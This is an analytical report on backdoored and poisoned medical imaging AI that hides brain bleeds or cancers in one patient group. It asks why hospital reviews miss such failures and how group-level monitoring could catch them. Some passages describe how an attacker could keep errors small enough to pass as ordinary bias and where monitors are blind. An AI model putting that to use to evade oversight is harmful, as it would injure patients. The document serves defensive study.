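In the records, the model looks slightly better for group B, although it misses 40% more of that group's disease. Epidemiologists call this verification bias, and it could hide much of the harm done by a backdoor that targets people who rarely get a second test.

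The evaluation by Chavoshi and colleagues has a related limitation. They used radiologists' reports as the reference diagnosis, so a bleed that both the radiologist and the software missed counts as a correct "normal".

The size of existing racial differences in testing depends on how researchers measure them. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) analysed emergency visits at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Matching patients by age, sex, complaint and urgency narrowed the gap to 63.0% and 61.3%. White patients were also slightly more likely to have a blood culture, which can reveal a serious infection (10.3% against 9.5%). Black patients had more troponin tests, which help to diagnose heart attacks. So undertesting varies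 by test even within one emergency department, and records could understate missed cases of one disease while reflecting those of another fairly accurately.

Undertesting also affects how models learn because, as Chang and colleagues point out, developers often label untested patients as not having the disease. Every sick patient who went untested is then wrongly labelled healthy. Kulkarni and colleagues produced the same error on purpose when they relabelled one group's pneumonias. The matched Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer blood cultures. If that meant 8% fewer recorded infections, the effect on the labels would fall between the 5% and 10% attack rates in the pneumonia experiment. The true loss is probably smaller, because doctors tend to skip the test when infection seems unlikely. Still, someone who examined only the finished dataset might be unable to tell whether undertesting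 or a deliberate attack had caused the wrong labels.

*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 study of dementia prediction, describes the same problem among poorer patients who never get a formal diagnosis. Its researchers expect the missing diagnoses to inflate the false negative rate recorded for those patients. That could happen if the model would have identified the undiagnosed patients. But a patient recorded as healthy can't count as a false negative, so undertesting could just as easily make the rate look too low.

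### A difference that medicine accepted

The race term in kidney-function estimates shows how long a systematic difference can pass as normal. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In the studies behind the standard US equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than white participants with the same measured kidney function, a difference doctors often attributed to muscle mass. The equations therefore adjusted for race, and the 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, so the kidneys appeared to work about 16% better.

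The adjustment had serious consequences for patients near a threshold. An American with failing kidneys can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex had an estimate of 20.9 and did not. The US transplant network barred the adjustment in 2022 and then told hospitals to correct the waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported.

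The multiplier was used openly, and many laboratory reports printed two results side by side, one for Black patients and one for everybody else. The practice lasted because it had a medical explanation, and the average difference in creatinine was real. A backdoor's errors would have no such official backing, but people might explain them by assuming, for instance, that the group's disease is harder to see or that its members come to hospital late.

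Errors in pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, went largely uncorrected even though no official explanation justified them. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites the devices as a source of racial bias in medical data. Jubran and Tobin reported less accurate readings in Black patients in 1990. Thirty years later, Sjoding and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 2020) examined readings that had seemed acceptable and found that blood oxygen was dangerously low in 11.7% of those from Black patients, compared with 3.6% of those from white patients.

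### Whether a backdoor would pass for bias

Abtahi and colleagues assume in their leading example that the missed cancers raise no immediate alarm because they look like known disparities. The history of the kidney equations and the oximeters makes that believable, but less so for a backdoor that does a lot of damage. In the hospitals that Trang and colleagues studied, sensitivity was about 8 points lower for the worst-served band of patients than for everyone else. A backdoor that cut the example network's sensitivity for the affected group from 95% to 50% would open a gap of 45 points. Where somebody calculates results by group, an attacker who wanted to blend in with ordinary bias by staying within 8 points could add only about 32 missed bleeds a year among the group's 400.

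One sign that could help distinguish a backdoor from an existing disparity is a sudden drop in a group's results. If the drop occurs on the day a hospital installs new software and nothing else has changed, the likely cause is the update rather than social disadvantage. However, an honest mistake by the manufacturer could cause the same drop, and a backdoor present from the beginning would not produce a sudden change. Abtahi and colleagues propose running the current version alongside earlier ones and asking radiologists to review the cases where the versions give different results. They describe the method as unvalidated, and it would fail if the earlier versions contained the same backdoor.

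Another sign of tampering is a failure that depends on something narrower than membership of the group, such as a mark that appears on only some of its members' scans. Ordinary faults can be narrow too. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial product on three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme and found large differences. If a group mostly attends a clinic with an unusual machine, its members will get worse results for that reason. But a machine affects the whole image, so other patients scanned on it should be affected as well. There is no legitimate reason for a small mark in the corner to change a diagnosis. This sign does not help detect label poisoning of the kind Kulkarni and colleagues tested, where the group's own anatomy is the trigger.

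A hospital can also run the same scans through another company's model. If both models do badly for the group, the cause is more likely to be the disease, the scanners or the reference diagnoses, although two models trained on the same poisoned public dataset could share a backdoor. If only one does badly, the fault is more likely to be in that model, but it may not be the result of an attack, because products vary widely even without tampering. In the Stockholm comparison of three products, sensitivity for bleeds ranged from 61% to 90%.

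The kind of case that the model misses may better distinguish a backdoor from bias. Ordinary software does worst on faint findings. For example, the product that Chavoshi and colleagues tested found 75.2% of small bleeds and 95.9% of those over 10 mm. A backdoor can hide a large bleed as easily as a small one, so an unusually high rate of missed large bleeds in only one group would be hard to explain as bias.

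Even strong signs of sabotage may not justify concluding that it occurred, because bias is so much more common. Suppose that one in 1,000 group-specific failures comes from a backdoor, which may be too high given that no case has been confirmed. A sign that is 20 times as likely with a backdoor as with bias would raise the probability to only about 2%. Three independent signs, each ten times as likely with a backdoor, would raise it to about 50%. A hospital that finds a gap and attributes it to bias will usually be right. Abtahi and colleagues are probably correct that a real backdoor would at first be mistaken for bias, but the hospital's reasoning would not have been careless.

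The cause matters less to patients, who need the right diagnosis and treatment whether the software missed a bleed because of an attacker, too little training data or an old scanner. Before the cause is known, the hospital can stop relying on the model for the affected group, have radiologists read that group's scans without it and recheck the group's past scans. Treating the gap as a familiar disparity that needs no action would be a serious mistake whether the cause was an attack or bias.

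The cause becomes important when the hospital chooses a lasting repair. Retraining on more scans from the group may improve the model's average results for that group while a backdoor trigger still causes errors for some of its members. Those patients would then depend on a model that the hospital believes it has fixed.

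## How missed findings reach hospital quality review

A hospital can compare its results between patient groups only if it finds out about the diagnoses it missed. Suppose a patient in the affected group comes to the example network with a small bleed. The software marks the scan as normal, the radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home. The network may discover the miss in several ways, but hospitals mostly use these methods to study one patient's care or one doctor's reading.

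### A second look at the scan

Missed findings are corrected soonest when a colleague rereads the scan. In many hospitals, trainees read emergency scans overnight and a consultant checks their reports afterwards. A disagreement between the original report and a later reading of the same scan is called a discrepancy. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 overnight CT and MRI exams, and 5.6% of the exams had one serious enough to change the patient's treatment. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* reports discrepancies in 14% of 1,250 CT scans, and in 16% of the brain scans among them.

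This check can correct an error within a day or so, but it only happens where a junior doctor reads first. If a consultant read the scan alone, nobody may look at it again until the patient returns with a worse headache and has another scan. For a bleed, that could take days or weeks. For the lung cancers that X-rays missed in Leeds, the median time to diagnosis was 204 days.

The radiologist who reads the new scan will usually compare it with the old one and may then see the blood. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a British consultation draft, says this second radiologist should help add a correction to the original report and make sure the patient's doctor hears about it if it affects care. The draft also encourages the second radiologist to tell the first one directly. None of these steps requires anyone to check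 what the software showed at the time.

### Random re-reading

The American College of Radiology (ACR) requires the US imaging facilities it accredits to run one of two quality programmes for their physicians. One is scored peer review, in which a second radiologist re-reads randomly selected studies and grades any disagreement with the original report. The facility then compiles statistics by type of scan, both for each physician and for the whole facility.

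If the example network re-read 5% of its head CTs, reviewers would look at 2,500 scans a year. The earlier estimate, probably a high one, was that a backdoor would cause radiologists to miss about 35 more bleeds a year. On average, the sample would include about two of those, and in roughly one year out of six it would include none.

The reviewers would also find 75 to 125 ordinary errors in the sample, since radiologists make errors in 3–5% of their everyday readings, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. If 20 radiologists share the work, each would have about four to six errors on record. The two extra misses would probably belong to different people, and neither would stand out. Reviewers could also repeat a miss if they see the same false "normal" on the screen.

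A rate of 5% is closer to a target than to normal practice. In the mid-2010s, AuntMinnieEurope's *Make peer feedback part of your PACS, urges RCR* reported that the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) wanted all British departments to reach it within four years. Nine in ten NHS imaging departments still do no formal peer review, according to RAD Magazine's *With nine out of 10 skipping peer review* (2026). That figure comes from a company that has an interest in the gap because it sells peer-review software, though the company cites the college's 2025 audit. ACR's own peer-review system, RADPEER, has no minimum number of reviews per physician.

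Higher review rates are possible. Moscow's outpatient hospitals sent 6% of CT and MRI studies (23,199 of 380,515) for random review in about a year, according to *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology*.

Radiologists also leave some of their assigned reviews undone. In the pilot study *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, they completed 76% of 2,241 reviews, and one radiologist completed only 26%. At a 76% completion rate, a hospital that aimed to re-read 5% of scans would re-read 3.8%, and those scans would include about 1.3 of the extra misses a year.

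### Learning meetings

ACR's other option is peer learning. Radiologists submit cases that others can learn from, including errors and excellent diagnoses, and discuss them without assigning blame. The facility must not use what it learns in individual performance evaluations. Because the cases aren't a random sample, they can't be used to calculate an error rate. In 2026 ACR announced *RADPEER QI*, a programme that lets radiologists do peer review and peer learning on one platform.

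British departments hold similar meetings. Under standards in force since 2020, the Royal College of Radiologists expects at least six a year. Each radiologist should attend half of them and contribute at least one case a year, so a department with 20 radiologists could meet the standard with 20 cases a year. The missed bleed in the example might wait two months for the next meeting, and it could be passed over for other kinds of misses.

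The college's draft would make these meetings more useful for finding faulty software. For a case involving AI, the department would record the tool's name and version where known, what the tool showed and what the radiologist did. A designated person would review the AI cases at least every quarter, and departments could share them through a searchable national library. The guidance is not mandatory, though, and the case template has no field for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity.

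Departments are also more likely to collect AI errors when the radiologist and the software disagree, because the radiologist knows at once that there may be a case to submit. A backdoor does most of its harm when both miss a finding. The draft has a category for these cases, but nobody recognises them until something else reveals the finding.

The draft requires learning meetings to be kept strictly separate from formal investigations, so that people feel safe admitting mistakes. Investigators may not use the meeting's records, but the person who runs the meetings can pass on concerns about a system. Someone could therefore still look for patterns across cases. In *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?*, Koo and Smith (2019) looked for patterns in five years of cases from meetings in Leeds and found recurring errors.

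### Incident reports

An incident report begins when a member of staff recognises a problem and fills in a form, but often nobody does. US government investigators found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49% of them. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, in many cases staff did not regard the event as harm or said it was not standard practice to record it. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture.

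Hospitals find far less harm through voluntary reports alone. Classen and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2011) compared three ways of detecting harm at three US hospitals and found 393 adverse events, four of which the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up. Both studies looked at harm during a hospital stay. A missed bleed that surfaces after the patient has gone home, or at another hospital, is probably even less likely to be reported.

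When staff do file a report, they may not mention the software. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report safety events to a state database. The state's Patient Safety Authority searched it for events involving AI and found very few that described AI as a cause (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, 2025). In most of the reports it examined, AI had helped prevent or detect a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed.

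The agency warns that these numbers may be too low. Its analysts can overlook a case if the reporter doesn't write "AI" or the product's name, and some staff don't know that a device uses AI. The agency now asks hospitals to include both in the event description.

A survey of 124 people, mostly hospital quality and safety leaders, suggests that hospitals are often unsure whether their AI tools have made errors. Pennic (2026) reports in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* that, in the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether errors had occurred. Only 9% said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. ECRI, the patient safety organisation behind the survey, has since opened its confidential reporting network to reports of AI errors. Respondents most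 often encountered software that drafts clinical notes, so the figures are weak evidence about imaging AI.

### Deaths, complaints and lawsuits

If the patient with the missed bleed dies in hospital, doctors may discuss the case, usually within weeks or months, at a morbidity and mortality meeting, where a department reviews deaths and serious complications. But these meetings cover only some of the cases that qualify. Hutter and colleagues (Journal of the American College of Surgeons, 2006) compared one surgical department's meetings with a systematic review of patient records and found that the meetings had left out about half of the deaths and three quarters of the complications.

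Doctors don't always call an error an error when they discuss a case, either. Pierluissi and colleagues (JAMA, 2003) observed 332 case presentations at four US teaching hospitals. An error had caused harm in 42% of the surgical cases and 18% of the internal medicine cases. When an error had caused harm, the internal medicine doctors called it an error about half the time. In the example, surgeons might spend the meeting discussing whether they could have operated sooner, and treat the normal scan report as part of the patient's history.

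A complaint or lawsuit starts with the patient or family, who must first learn that someone missed the bleed. Few injured patients sue. Localio and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 1991) found that only eight of 280 New York patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. At that rate, the example network would face about one claim a year, even if all 35 extra misses a year led to negligent injuries. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution in a study by Studdert and colleagues (New England Journal of Medicine, 2006).

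A lawsuit can uncover things that no routine review would, because lawyers can demand documents. One helped expose the Practice Fusion scheme. But the main question for a jury is usually whether the doctor was at fault. In an experiment Bernstein describes in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), mock jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already displayed. Radiologists could protect themselves by reading each scan before and after seeing the AI's result, but the hospital would not learn from this that the software was at fault.

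### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening has the most systematic method of finding missed disease. When a woman in the English programme develops cancer between two screening rounds, staff retrieve her earlier mammograms and reviewers judge whether the cancer was visible on them. They classify the original reading as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. The programme learns of most of these cancers through cancer registries, so it doesn't depend on someone deciding to report them.

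The main drawback is delay. Bennett and colleagues (British Journal of Cancer, 2011) measured how often cancers appeared after a normal screening result in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The rates were 0.55 per 1,000 women in the first year, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. So about four in five of these cancers appeared more than a year after the mammogram, and the audit takes more time.

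The audit also leaves out cancers that the next screening round finds. If a backdoor took away AI's benefit for 8,000 women in a programme of 100,000, the MASAI results imply that screening would find about 11 fewer cancers among them, but that they would have about 14 interval cancers over two years instead of 12, a difference too small to notice.

A backdoor that hid many obvious tumours would be easier to find, because reviewers would classify more of the group's mammograms as unsatisfactory. But their judgement can depend on whether they know about the later findings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a study of women with breast cancer in which reviewers saw signs of the disease on 41% of earlier mammograms when they read them blind, and on 75% when they knew about the later findings.

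US rules focus more on individual doctors. Diagnostic Imaging's *ACR's facility accreditation rules add MD peer review* explains that ACR leaves mammography out of its peer-review requirement because the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act already covers it. The federal rules require each facility to audit its mammography results every year, for each doctor who reads mammograms and for all of them together. A facility must also review a woman's earlier mammograms if it learns that she later developed breast cancer. The rules do not require a breakdown by software version or patient ethnicity.

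### Why the pattern stays hidden

Any of these reviews could examine the missed bleed without anyone learning that the software had called the scan normal. The table shows typical practice, and individual hospitals may keep more records.

| Route | What reviewers try to settle | Is the software's output kept? | Is the patient's group kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at a scan | Whether to correct the report | Only if the hospital saved it with the scan | In the patient's record, but nobody adds up the cases |
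| Scored peer review | Whether the second reader agrees with the first | Not required by ACR | Not required by ACR |
| Learning meeting | What colleagues can learn | Yes in the British draft, not required by ACR | No field in the British draft, not required by ACR |
| Incident report | What went wrong and how much harm it did | If the reporter mentions it | Often age and sex, less often ethnicity |
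| Mortality meeting | Whether better care could have prevented the death | If somebody looks it up | In the case history, but nobody adds up the cases |
| Lawsuit | Who was at fault | If the lawyers request it | In the case file, but nobody adds up the cases |
| Interval cancer audit | Whether the cancer was visible earlier | Not in the standard categories | Usually age, while other traits vary |

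Reporting rules reinforce the focus on the radiologist. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), a named person must approve anything AI contributes and take responsibility for the final report. Patients need that accountability. The standards also say that reports should label AI-generated content, but software that misses a bleed may add nothing to the report that could be labelled.

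Nicoleta Economou, who runs AI governance at Duke Health in North Carolina, says many hospitals have no consistent way to connect a safety event with a particular AI system. She warns in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that software can repeat an error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it.

In the example network, much depends on how a hospital sorts its cases. If radiologists miss 2.7% of bleeds without a backdoor, the rate used earlier, they would miss 135 of the network's 5,000 bleeds a year. The backdoor would raise this to 170. Suppose half of these misses are eventually discovered, which is probably optimistic, and the hospital puts all 85 on one list.

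If the hospital sorted its list of missed bleeds by radiologist, it would find about four misses for each of 20 radiologists, roughly one of which would be due to the backdoor. Sorting by patient group would reveal 23 misses in a group that makes up 8% of patients, where about seven would be expected. That excess would give the hospital a good reason to investigate, although it would not prove tampering. The list would still omit patients whose missed bleeds never lead to another test.

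The software version and the software's output on each scan could help to narrow down the cause. If the group's misses began to rise after an update, the hospital would have reason to look at that update first. If the software had called nearly all of the group's missed bleeds normal, the hospital would have reason to suspect the software. The bleeds that the Moscow radiologists missed, by contrast, were clearly human errors, because the software had flagged them all.

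### A better form, and what it would cost

Duke is adding a flag to its incident form so staff can indicate that AI was involved. MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Washington area, has a similar option, but its safety researcher Raj Ratwani calls it "a weak solution" because staff may blame an error on something else. They may also not notice the error. In simulations he describes, 75% of physicians failed to catch a mistake in a message that AI had drafted for them.

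It would be better for the hospital's computers to fill in this part of the form. When someone reports a missed finding, the system could add the software's name and version, its output on that scan, and the patient's age, sex and recorded ethnicity. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that reports of suspected drug reactions already include the patient's characteristics and the drug's batch number. Like a batch number, a software version shows which patients received the same product.

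Learning meetings would need a smaller change. Departments that adopt the British draft could add the patient's group to the AI case template, then count cases by version and group at the quarterly review as well as discussing them. They would need to take care with very small groups, where a few details could identify a patient.

One objection to adding reviews is that hospitals can't keep up with the ones they already have. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, the people who process incident reports, many of them unit managers with other duties, describe compiling statistics by hand on slow software. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* cites an estimate that re-reading 5% of just five types of radiology exam would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year. In the example network, reviewing 2,500 head CTs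 at 8 to 14 minutes each would take between 330 and 580 hours.

This objection is strong against re-reading many more scans but weaker against automatic fields, which would take clinicians almost no time. Somebody would still have to set up the fields, check the counts and follow up false alarms. If only one miss in ten was found, the example network would list 17 cases a year. Four or five would come from the affected group, where one or two would be expected. A busy manager could easily attribute that to chance, especially if other groups had also had bad years for no particular reason.

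The network could also take half of its 2,500 re-reads from the affected group. Reviewers would then see about 11 of the 35 extra misses instead of two. But the network would have to decide in advance which groups to sample more heavily, and the backdoor might affect one that nobody had thought to check.

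## Monitoring a model's accuracy by patient group

Hospital reviews usually find missed bleeds one at a time. A hospital network that compared every model output with a diagnosis, and counted errors separately for each patient group, could notice a backdoor much sooner. In the example network, detection could take from two weeks to several years, depending mainly on how many of the affected group's bleeds the backdoor hides.

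### What hospitals track now

Much of today's monitoring checks whether the software is running and whether its inputs have changed. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 imaging algorithms that its own staff developed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking them with control charts, which plot a count over time against limits for normal variation. When the weekly run counts for two algorithms fell to zero, staff found that the hospital's systems had stopped sending those algorithms the right images. Wrong outputs are discovered mainly when a staff member notices one and files a ticket.

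Clalit Health Services in Israel monitors the inputs to a model that predicts which patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test in mid-2023. A backdoor would not trigger an alarm for software faults or for shifts in inputs, because the software would run normally on the usual mix of patients.

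To measure accuracy, a hospital needs a reference diagnosis for each scan. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, notes that hospitals can't calculate true sensitivity in real time. It suggests comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final report instead.

Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), monitors AI accuracy across many hospitals. The college's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) explains that a language model extracts the diagnosis from each de-identified report, and the registry calculates how often the diagnostic AI agreed with it. The registry covers brain bleeds, neck fractures and about ten other uses. Hospitals can investigate disagreements locally and compare their results with national benchmarks. When Radiology Business published *ACR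 expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, four health systems were fully live on the registry and dozens more were joining.

The American College of Radiology has explained how its Assess-AI registry works but has not reported how accurate the monitored products were. The registry collects patient demographics, so it could compare patient groups, but the benchmarks on the *Assess-AI* page instead compare hospitals by region, facility type, trauma level and urban or rural setting.

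At least one open platform for running imaging models inside a hospital, PACS-AI, reports each model's performance by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). It also logs the model version and output for every scan, which would help investigators work out when a failure began.

### Charting errors as they occur

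A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each correct result. A version that looks for a doubling in the odds of a missed bleed works like this:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + W)

- If the model misses the bleed, W = ln 2 − ln(1 + p).
- If the model catches it, W = −ln(1 + p).

Here p is the probability that a normally working model would miss that patient's bleed. Hospitals can set it higher for patients whose bleeds are usually harder to see, so that a run of difficult cases doesn't set off the alarm. If p is 5%, a miss adds 0.64 and a catch subtracts 0.05. A normally working model then catches 19 bleeds for each one it misses, so the score keeps falling back towards zero.

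The hospital chooses a limit in advance and investigates when the score reaches it. With a limit of 3, five misses within nine bleeds would trigger an investigation. If the model began to miss a third of a group's bleeds, the score would reach the limit after about 18 bleeds on average. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real failure.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested charts of this kind on two commercial chest X-ray products. They had no reference diagnoses, so they charted how often each product reported a finding, adjusted for age and sex, and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds. Across 898 X-rays from one NHS trust, the rates for most findings were stable, but four charts signalled a change.

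Neither vendor had updated its software, so the four signals probably came from chance or from changes in the patients. The researchers set each chart's limit to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and did not correct for the number of charts. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

The platform used in the study kept raw data for only 30 days, so the second trust's data expired before the researchers could analyse these charts. Investigating a suspected backdoor could require records going back years.

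### How long the example network would need

Suppose first that the example network promptly learns the correct diagnosis for every scan. It expects the model to miss 5% of bleeds and wants to know how many bleeds it must check to detect a higher rate. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the failure. For large counts, the standard formula is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

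In this formula, p₀ is the normal miss rate and p₁ is the miss rate with the backdoor. The formula is unreliable for small counts, so the figures below for the affected group come from exact binomial probabilities.

| Share of the group's bleeds that set off the backdoor | Patients checked | Sensitivity with the backdoor | Bleeds needed | Time needed | Bleeds hidden by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
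| 30% | Affected group | 66.5% | 12 | 11 days | 3 |
| 30% | Whole network | 92.7% | About 640 | 7 weeks | 15 |
| 5% | Affected group | 90.3% | 184 | 5–6 months | 9 |
| 5% | Whole network | 94.6% | About 21,000 | 4 years | 80 |

In the first row, the network would investigate if the model missed at least three of 12 bleeds. A normal model would miss that many about 2% of the time, and the backdoored one 82% of the time. The large-count formula would have given a minimum of only seven bleeds for this row and about 160 for the third.

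Checking the group separately helps most when the backdoor is rarely active. Monitoring only the network's overall sensitivity would reveal a problem within two months if the backdoor affects 30% of the group's bleeds, but would take four years if it affects 5%. By then the model would probably have changed for other reasons.

A one-off audit may be too small to detect even the stronger backdoor. The UK audit by Pettet and colleagues included 112 bleeds, which gave a confidence interval for sensitivity of 77.8% to 91.6%. If 8% of those bleeds came from an affected group, the audit would have included only nine bleeds from that group.

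### When the diagnoses are incomplete

In practice, hospitals mostly have to rely on radiologists' reports, which omit bleeds that both the radiologist and the software missed. The stronger backdoor would probably still be visible, because it would make the model miss 134 of the group's 400 bleeds a year. If radiologists repeated a third of those misses, about the highest rate in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, their reports would still identify the other 89. The measured miss rate would be 25% instead of the true 33.5%.

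Radiologists would have to miss about 90% of the cases that the model misses in the affected group to bring the group's measured miss rate down to the expected 5%. Even then, a comparison with other patients could expose the failure. If radiologists missed 90% of the model's missed cases in all patients, the measured miss rate would be 5% in the affected group but only 0.5% in other patients.

This comparison would weaken if radiologists came to rely more on the software. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. The odds of acceptance rose by about 8% with each session at one trust, but the researchers found no such rise at the other. They could not tell whether readers at the first trust had come to rely too much on the AI or had learned that it was usually right.

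If software clears scans alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare its results with. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. The sample would need to include enough patients from each group to compare the groups.

#### Errors in reading the reports

Using a language model to extract diagnoses from reports saves a great deal of work but adds errors of its own. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had a disease. They found that a perfect diagnostic model would appear to have a sensitivity of only 53% if the language model wrongly labelled 10% of the healthy patients as sick. (Their abstract gives the same result for a 5% error rate, but that would produce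 an apparent sensitivity of 69%.)

Smaller errors by the language model can also distort the results. The affected group in the example network has 3,600 scans a year without a bleed. If the language model misread 1% of those reports as describing a bleed, the diagnostic software would correctly call nearly all of those 36 scans normal, but they would be counted as misses. They would outnumber the 20 real misses that a sound model makes. The false misses would inflate the miss rate even more in a group with fewer real bleeds, so language-model errors could suggest a disparity that doesn't exist.

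*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Nine language models read the reports, and the researchers used their answers to evaluate a commercial product that detects bleeds. Some of the language models misclassified scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull. The product's agreement score ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect, depending on which language models supplied the reference diagnosis.

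Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly from cases where the product and the language models disagreed, and could not tell from 14% of them whether the patient had a bleed. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge that the original radiologists had seen the product's output, so the study could not count bleeds that both they and the product missed.

A larger evaluation by Rohren and colleagues covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices. According to Flanders and colleagues, Rohren's team checked the images and reports of 200 scans by hand, all of which the software had flagged. That is a reasonable way to study false alarms, but any bleeds that a backdoor hid would be among the unflagged scans.

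A hospital can reduce labelling errors by having a radiologist check every scan that the software called normal but whose report seems to mention a bleed. With a 1% labelling error, the example network would have about 670 such scans a year. Checking them would be much less work than the 2,500 random re-readings considered earlier, but it would not find the bleeds that both the software and the first radiologist missed.

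#### Counting flags without a diagnosis

The network could also track how often the software flags scans from each group, as Luis and colleagues did for chest X-ray findings. Shared misses don't affect this count. With a specificity of 94%, a sound model would flag about 596 of the group's 4,000 scans a year. The stronger backdoor would reduce this to 482, which the network could detect in about 12 weeks. The weaker one would remove only 19 flags a year and take more than eight years to detect.

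This method works best if an update introduces the backdoor. If the backdoor was there from the start, the hospital has no normal period for comparison. A fall in flags could also mean that fewer people in the group are having bleeds.

### Many groups, few patients

The network doesn't know in advance which group to check. If it tested 20 groups once each, and each test had an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have a 64% chance of at least one. It could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence for each group. It would then take 19 bleeds, or about 17 days, to detect the stronger backdoor and about 330 bleeds, or ten months, to detect the weaker one.

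Repeated testing adds false alarms. If the network applied the 12-bleed test to each new set of 12 bleeds in the group, it would run about 33 tests a year and get a false alarm roughly every 18 months. With 20 groups of that size, it would get about 13 false alarms a year.

Missing data slows monitoring. If ethnicity defined the affected group and 30% of the group's records didn't state it, the 184 bleeds would take nearly eight months to accumulate. The trigger could also be a trait by which hospitals don't usually group results, such as body weight, which Joe and colleagues used in their attack on hospital records. A missed diagnosis may never be counted if the patient doesn't have a second test.

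Pooling results from several hospitals would help with small groups. A hospital that sees 20 bleeds a year in a group would need more than nine years to reach 184, while twenty such hospitals using the same model could reach it together in under six months. Pooling would be particularly useful if the backdoor came from the manufacturer, because every hospital using the model would have the same fault.

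#### What privacy law allows

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes this kind of analysis harder. They write that most US institutions avoid searching for unusual patterns across identifiable records because they fear breaking HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In Europe, the GDPR limits how organisations reuse health data and make automated decisions about people.

Their most detailed example is an attack in which hundreds of people visit clinics with invented symptoms to corrupt the records that models learn from. To find these people, a hospital would have to look for suspicious patients, which raises harder legal questions than checking its own software. HIPAA lets hospitals use patient data for quality assessment. Abtahi and colleagues call the restrictions operational hurdles "rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

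Hospitals can also pool results without sharing patient records. In the system that Luis and colleagues tested, each trust processed its own X-rays and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. The calculations here would need only counts of bleeds and misses by patient group. Very small counts could still identify a patient, so hospitals might have to combine several months of data before sharing the counts.

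### Comparing the model with others

A hospital can run other models on the same scans and look for disagreements. This doesn't require a reference diagnosis, and it can raise an alert while the patient is still in hospital.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a system at Stanford to monitor an FDA-cleared product that detects brain bleeds. They trained five models to do the same task and ran them alongside the product on 2,919 head CTs, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. When the product called a scan normal, the system warned the radiologist only if all five models detected a bleed.

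The reported counts imply that the product missed 532 of the bleeds. This assumes that "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's output, the only reading that fits the dataset's totals. In 117 of the missed cases (22%), all five monitoring models also classified the scan as normal. The reported accuracy gains imply that the warning would have appeared for only about one in five missed bleeds.

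The system might do much better against a backdoor. Fang and colleagues found that the monitoring models mostly failed on very faint bleeds, whereas a backdoor could hide obvious ones. All five monitoring models also detected 632 (81%) of the 783 bleeds that the product detected. If a backdoor had made the product label those scans normal, all five models' results would have differed from the product's and the warning would have appeared.

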